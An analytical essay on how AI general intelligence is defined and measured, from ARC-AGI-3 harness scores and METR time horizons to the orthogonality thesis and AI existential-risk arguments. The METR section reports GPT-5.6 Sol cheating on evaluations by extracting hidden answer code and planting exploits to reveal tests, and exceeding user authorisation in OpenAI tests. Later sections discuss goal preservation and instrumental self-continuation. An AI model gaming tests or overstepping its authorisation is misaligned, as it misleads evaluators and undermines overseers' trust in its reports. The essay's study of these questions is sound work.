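Feser goes further and claims that we already know AI isn't intelligent. Like Searle, he argues that programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares AI to a stage magician, whose tricks can't be real magic however convincing they become, because his methods are only sleight of hand. Feser is assuming that a program's methods can't produce understanding, which is what the other side disputes. His comparison also doesn't help us know what to expect from AI. A commenter on his post asked whether there is anything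 in particular that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. The post gives no clear example. Feser says that programs sometimes make mistakes that reveal a lack of understanding, but adds that fixing them would only make the simulation more convincing.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) thinks the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour without assuming understanding. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require cognitive behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. This standard seems wrong, because if neuroscientists one day explained everything people say in terms of nerve cells, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever understood anything.

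The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for looking at the mechanism in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He brings up the look-up table and argues that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of all the evidence. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we should look more closely if we know many people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, it isn't prejudice to consider that engineers built a machine and that it never grew up or went to school.

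Maudlin is right that such facts can count as evidence about minds. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, and the lookup table example can't establish that, because a language model doesn't work by looking up whole conversations.

### Does general intelligence require agency?

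Much of the exchange at Daily Nous was about agency. Chen and colleagues had accepted that the language models of early 2026 did not form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering correctly but only when asked, and said that such an oracle would still be intelligent.

Will Conner, a commenter, found this much too hasty. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. If so, a system without agency can't be generally intelligent, however good its answers are. He also disagreed with Chen and colleagues about embodiment. They had argued that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.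 Conner replied that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions, and that the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. In his view, the reason to require a body is that an agent needs feedback from its surroundings, whether or not it has a human shape.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition seemed to shift. Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, but said that requiring control of a body was human-centred bias. An alien that can't move would lack some human abilities, so it might fail their own definition. They could answer that the definition requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks, or that moving isn't a cognitive task, but then they would have to say which tasks count. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The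 philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that there is a single scale of generality. He thinks humans are more general than thermostats, but that some animals, companies and AI systems are too different from us for anyone to say which is more general.

None of these objections shows that the machines can't do what Chen and colleagues reported. Marcus does question the machines' abilities in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that good benchmark scores, even across many tasks, are not enough to establish general intelligence, because systems with high scores may reliably do only a small part of a typical job. Employers can check whether this is true without deciding what understanding is.

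Conner's requirement is more useful when read as a claim about ability. The woman whose boiler broke down in January had to form a new goal, finding a plumber, to keep her room warm. An oracle could have told her whom to call, but if nobody had thought to ask, the room would have stayed cold. We can test whether a system notices and deals with such problems, and the result matters whether or not we call the oracle intelligent.

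## What do the definitions say about present AI systems?

No test applies any of these definitions exactly, but researchers have built tests that approximate several of them. The same generation of AI systems can look superhuman on one of these tests and mediocre on another.

### Scores for human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to score AI systems under a human-modelled definition. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, a total of 27%, and GPT-5, its successor from 2025, a total of 57%:

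| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and its next lowest score was on speed. The three kinds of memory account for 22 of the 43 points it missed. Its total was more than double GPT-4's, but its scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed were no higher.

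These scores are out of date, so we can't treat 57% as a measure of present AI. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only these two models. OpenAI has since released several more, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Newer models might also have improved in ways that the score can't show. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because Hendrycks and colleagues ask only for what a well-educated adult can do. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that this model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. Even if this is true, it would add no points to the model's score. The score also leaves out physical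 skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it doesn't directly predict which work machines will take over.

Reynolds says that the usual workarounds for missing memory storage only "fake persistence". Whether this is faking depends on the definition of intelligence. If a test measures only how well a system learns a new task, the workarounds can count as part of the system, and whether they are included can greatly change the result.

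### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win.

According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize set its human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A player who finishes a level by pressing buttons at random for hours therefore does much worse than one who quickly understands it.

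The test is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, because the number of actions measures how much experience the player needed. His definition also adjusts for prior knowledge, which the test covers less well. The games require only basic ideas that everybody has, but the score doesn't show how much a model practiced on similar games during training.

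ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and memory and manages the information it receives.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

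| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

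TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

### Where does the agent end?

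Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the two runs used the same model and differed only in how much of its own reasoning it could keep. Legg and Hutter's formula requires a line between agent and environment but doesn't determine where to draw it, so it can describe this in two ways. If the agent is the model alone, one agent faced two environments, one of which had a much better memory aid. If the harness is part of the agent, two agents faced the same games.

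There is good reason to count retained reasoning as part of the agent. A chess player who forgot her thinking after every move and had only a notepad to help her would play worse than before, and hardly anyone would say that her memory had been an outside tool. Counting retained reasoning is also the better choice for judging what GPT-6 Astra can do, because customers can use it with these features.

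The Standard harness is better for comparing models because ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Many reports, including TNW's, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW explains that the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the gap is still very large but smaller than the reported scores suggest.

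OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness before it released GPT-6 Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retained reasoning and compression tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building AI agents, claims a larger effect for Anthropic's Opus 5, with a score of 99.95% on its own harness against an official 30.16%. This figure comes from a vendor testing its own product and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a low score on the Standard harness is weak evidence of what a model could do with better support.

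Credit is harder to assign when the model can write programs. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human players had no such tools. That is right for a comparison with those players, but if a human player had written a program to solve the maze, we would credit her with the solution, and we should do the same for a model. The credit would belong to the harness's designers only if they had supplied the solution, as Block's programmers did when they filled in their table.

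None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra would now score well on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory test, because keeping its reasoning during a game is different from remembering what a user said a month ago.

Whether the model learns "as efficiently as a human", as ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires, depends on whether we count actions or money. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It compares less well on cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 it spent on the best run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. ARC Prize adds that the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

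ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, so a high score is good evidence that a system can learn new tasks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it can solve less clearly defined problems.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to measuring the ability to achieve set goals. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposes the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR's researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and test which tasks the model can complete.

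Suppose a model completes 97% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 70% of those that take two hours and 30% of those that take eight. A smooth curve through these results crosses 50% at four hours, so the model's horizon is four hours. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes. The same curve crosses 80% at about an hour and a quarter, so the model is that reliable only on much shorter tasks. For this reason, Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, and adds that a test of software tasks doesn't measure general intelligence.

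Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the time horizon scores success over many tasks, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans. The tasks are also far more uniform than the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

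The estimates become very uncertain as fewer tasks remain that models can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### Whose goal counts?

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work that contained exploits designed to reveal the hidden tests. The model's horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

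| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

A model's success rate depends on how we score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if we leave out the four cheating attempts.

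A goal-based definition ignores how an agent succeeds unless the goal includes conditions on the method, so it does not have to count cheating as success. A model that copies the answer achieves METR's goal if that goal is only to pass the automatic scorer, but not if it is to write a working program without looking at the answers. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward from the environment measures success, so a scorer with a bug rewards cheating. METR's researchers had to correct the reward by hand because the scorer did not capture their goal.

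The answer is different under optimization power, which measures results against the preferences we attribute to the agent. Yudkowsky would attribute whichever preferences best predict its behaviour. If a model cheats whenever it finds a loophole, a preference for a passing score predicts its behaviour better than a preference for doing the task as set, so its cheating counts as success.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, the best of the three figures for an employer who wants the work done properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. But the figure may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but removes all the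 data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends up to 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work.

The figure of over 270 hours is the most misleading because it reflects how long the tasks the model avoided would take a human, not how hard the loopholes were to find. Finding loopholes is still a real ability that anyone protecting a computer system should want to know about, but they would need a test designed to measure it.

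METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before METR published it, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI has since tested more directly whether its models keep to the goal they are given. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own models, and a model that behaves well in this test may still break other rules.

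### From set tasks to open-ended research

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

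The update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined this weakness more closely. They took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. An agent running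 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

Both agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the two papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, and both scores meant rejection.

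The agents started with reasonable ideas, some of them similar to the human authors', then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few kinds of detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that the whole approach could not work. The human author who graded the paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

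The agents could call on an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting either paper and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

By Newell and Simon's measure, the agents handled difficulties such as a crashed computer well but did badly when their whole approach had failed. A benchmark made up of problems like the crash would have shown only their success.

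Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and saw many of the same failures. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. Although the same model had often cheated on METR's tasks, its behavior here shows that it doesn't always pursue a high score by any means. METR believes that the wording of the task and the instructions in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

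The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The low scores are still not very surprising, since the agents' own reviewer was also negative. GPT-6 Astra and its successors might do better.

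Newer models still struggle with some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The two models in the title led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff show a similar gap. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. Staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2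 Astra.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam is right that a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to a laboratory where agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. But the same data show rapid progress, since in March the agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The trend is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, staff may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved.

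### What success costs

Applying definitions that divide results by resources requires prices as well as scores. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. This is close to Hanson's proposal to compare systems by how their output varies with their inputs, with all inputs converted into money.

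METR measured expenditure horizons, the budgets at which AI agents and people do equally well, in a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 a run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At $3,300, the best agent and a person would each speed up training by about 1.3%. The agent would do better than a person on a smaller budget and worse on a larger one. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The best models in the comparison were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra was not included.

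Two systems with similar scores on a test of skill can differ widely in cost. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. If so, Astra is modestly more skilled and about twenty times as efficient. IBTimes UK reports that the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's 122 tasks, so the two scores did not cover exactly the same tasks.

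A system that often fails can also be valuable. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at the company's public prices, and the top tenth by usage used around $23,000. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was at least 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. These staff build the agents, but their answers suggest that a 46% success rate is worth a lot when someone can check the results and discard the failures.

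The tests and their latest results compare as follows:

| Definition | Nearest test | Latest result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to human abilities | Ten abilities chosen by Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5: 57%, with 0 out of 10 for memory storage | No score for newer models, and no credit for exceeding an educated adult |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% on the Standard harness, 99.9% on the Provider Adapter | Games with fixed rules; prior training not measured |
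| Success at set goals | METR's time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours; GPT-6 Astra: about a working week, as Faisal reports | Mostly software tasks that a computer can score |
| Success at open-ended goals | Research questions set by Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8: 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 | Two papers, and no models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Results relative to resources | METR's expenditure horizon | Six models: $0 to $3,300 | One contest, with an uncertain human cost |
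| Real understanding | None that Feser would accept | None | No agreement on what would count as evidence |

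## What can the definition tell us about future AI?

Future AI systems can't be tested yet, so forecasts about them often rest on what the forecaster means by "intelligent". A goal-based definition supports very few of these forecasts. A future system that is highly intelligent in this sense will be good at achieving goals in many environments, but we can't tell from this which goals it will pursue, or whether it will pursue any when nobody has given it a task.

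### Any intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else, as when someone saves money to buy a boat. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. For example, a dull machine might aim to cure cancer, and a brilliant one might aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

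Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He illustrates this with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, for example at getting dentists to see him on Tuesdays.

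If intelligence included caring about the right things, Parfit's man would be less intelligent and the thesis would be false. A critic can reject the thesis simply by defining intelligence differently. Bostrom chose his definition because he wanted to predict what different systems would do, and a system with terrible goals can still have enormous effects.

Bostrom's definition doesn't imply that a highly intelligent agent has good goals, but some other fact about minds might prevent such an agent from keeping a silly or cruel goal. Similarly, the definition of a mammal sets no minimum size, but a mammal as small as a housefly would probably lose heat faster than it could replace it by eating.

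The most discussed candidate is moral knowledge. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever knows them, a large share of the points on Bostrom's graph are impossible. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that an agent's other desires could override its moral beliefs, or that an agent could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully. These possibilities are plausible, but they don't follow from the definition.

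*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* supports a narrower version of the thesis more directly. It starts with AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, as an example of an agent that could have essentially any goal. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Similarly, a very tall person could have tiny feet, but few do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then using it as if it made hostile AI likely. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis doesn't imply that we could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal we choose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes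 only that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare.

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers know how to give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copy a human brain, the copy may inherit the person's motives. And some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. None of these predictions can be made from the machine's intelligence alone, because the first two depend on how people made it and the third depends on it having a goal.

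Training provides some evidence that AI systems can become skilled at pursuing many different goals. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Engineers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any kind of reward, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some systems trained on video games have found ways to score points without playing as intended, and have become highly skilled at pointless activities such as moving in circles forever.

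Dung leaves open whether this result extends to much broader abilities. Perhaps a system can learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems only from certain rewards, in which case we could infer something about its goals from its abilities. It is also harder to identify the final goal of a system trained in some other way.

We may not be able to infer a system's goal even from the reward used to train it. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching its charger, which always stands by the door. The robot may learn to look for the charger or to go to the door, and it will earn the same reward either way. To find out which it learned, the engineers would have to move the charger and see where the robot goes.

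*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual stories about machines with bizarre goals highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This is a good point about organisms, but those values need not be good ones. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest to survive. If the point applies to machines, it suggests that they will come to value whatever their training rewards, so we would have to look at the training to learn what those values will be.

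### Does the argument for danger use two meanings?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse those who warn of human extinction of changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through their argument. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
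3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but only because they then use different senses of intelligence. The first premise uses "superintelligent" as Bostrom defined it in 2014, to describe an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest. Ethics is one of those domains. In the second, "intelligence" means only skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal.

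An argument that combines the two meanings is invalid, even if broad intelligence includes narrow intelligence. By analogy, a person with any level of skill at arithmetic can have any degree of shyness. A good shopkeeper needs arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that a good shopkeeper can have any degree of shyness, because the job also involves talking to customers. Similarly, another part of broad intelligence might restrict an agent's goals.

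The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout, but Müller and Cannon argue that one of the premises then fails:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Premise 1: out of control | Premise 2: any goals | Result, according to Müller and Cannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, then narrow | True | True | Conclusion doesn't follow |
| Broad in both | True | Doubtful | Argument fails |
| Narrow in both | Doubtful | True | Argument fails |

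Their case against the broad meaning starts with humans, who think about their goals and sometimes revise them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could realize that this was a waste of a life, so a mind far better than ours should be able to realize it too.

Müller and Cannon argue against the narrow meaning by pointing out that programs such as AlphaGo play Go far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take account of facts outside the game, for instance that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But if a program can widen the frame far enough to think of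 robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, they see no reason why it should stop before asking whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

### A reply that uses one meaning

Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon count as narrow, requires success in a wide range of environments. AlphaGo is not very intelligent by that standard. A highly intelligent agent must cope with environments that contain people, power cables and off switches, so the definition already measures the ability to widen the frame. The general, for example, widens the frame when she gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and she does so without asking whether the war is worth winning. The first premise may still be false, but it doesn't need a broader meaning of intelligence.

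The second premise also allows for a machine that can think about ethics. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and that it sometimes would, but argues that it would judge that goal by the goal it already has. Suppose a machine wants to maximise the number of paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim. It compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it nearly always keeps the one it has. Dung makes the same point with a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the team he supports now.

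Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine obeys, the AI offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine agrees and rewrites its goal, but only because this will lead to more paperclips.

He also answers the charge that the line between possible and impossible thoughts is arbitrary. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. If a machine measures utility only by games of Go won, "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false, so the machine can consider the sentence and reject it. It can also understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without giving that any weight.

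Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the word "intelligence" is ambiguous, but the argument they criticize doesn't depend on that ambiguity. They infer what a superintelligence *would* want from what it *could* think about, and the orthogonality thesis rules out only that inference.

A weakness of the reply is that it assumes a machine with one final goal that determines all its decisions, including whether to keep that goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above paperclips, Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips. He concedes that this is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. People don't obviously have such goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, but hunger strikers override the drive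 for food. His better suggestion is that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning, even if nothing similar happens in people. Researchers can investigate this, since it is a claim about how training works.

### Would moral truth change the machine's mind?

The reply could also fail if morality is objective. Häggström argues that it would fail if three conditions all held: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three hold, but doesn't rule it out. Many specialists accept parts of this view. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them.

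Dung argues that internalism, the view that genuine moral judgments motivate by definition, wouldn't protect us even if it were true. Its defenders accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. They would have to say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that makes no genuine moral judgments.

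Even if all three of Häggström's conditions held, a machine that acted on the moral truth might not be good for us. If only pleasure mattered morally, the machine might replace human beings with something made from the same matter that experiences more pleasure.

Häggström concludes that uncertainty about these conditions lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. He puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. That estimate needs support beyond the two premises, which show at most that a disaster is possible. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so they disagree with him mainly about one argument for the danger.

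### What "superoptimizer" adds

Muehlhauser and Helm proposed the term "machine superoptimizer" because it doesn't suggest that the machine will be modest or honest. They add that the machine need not be sentient or understand anything in Searle's sense.

But the word "optimizer" also has associations. Readers will expect an optimizer to have a goal and, because optimizing means going as far as possible, never to be satisfied. Muehlhauser and Helm are right that nobody can predict from a machine's optimization power that it will at some point feel it has made enough paperclips, but that doesn't mean we can predict from it that the machine will keep making them.

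In a footnote, they explain that they mean a future machine with a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world. They contrast it with the reinforcement learners of their day, which might take control of their own reward signal. In most of their examples, the machine maximises something. If told to maximise pleasure, for instance, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. Engineers may be able to build such a machine, but its design is an assumption that doesn't follow from its being good at achieving goals.

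Bostrom argues that even a machine with a single, limited goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could acquire resources without limit. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to having made them correctly, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises that probability by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if checking has no downside for the machine, it will keep checking and look for more equipment to check with.

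The result changes if the machine counts each check as a loss of 0.1 percentage points. The first check is then worth making and the second isn't, so the machine stops after one. A machine that only has to reach 99% won't check at all. All three machines are equally good at making paperclips. The endless activity comes from maximising a probability without counting checks as a loss, and whether future systems will do that depends on how people build and train them.

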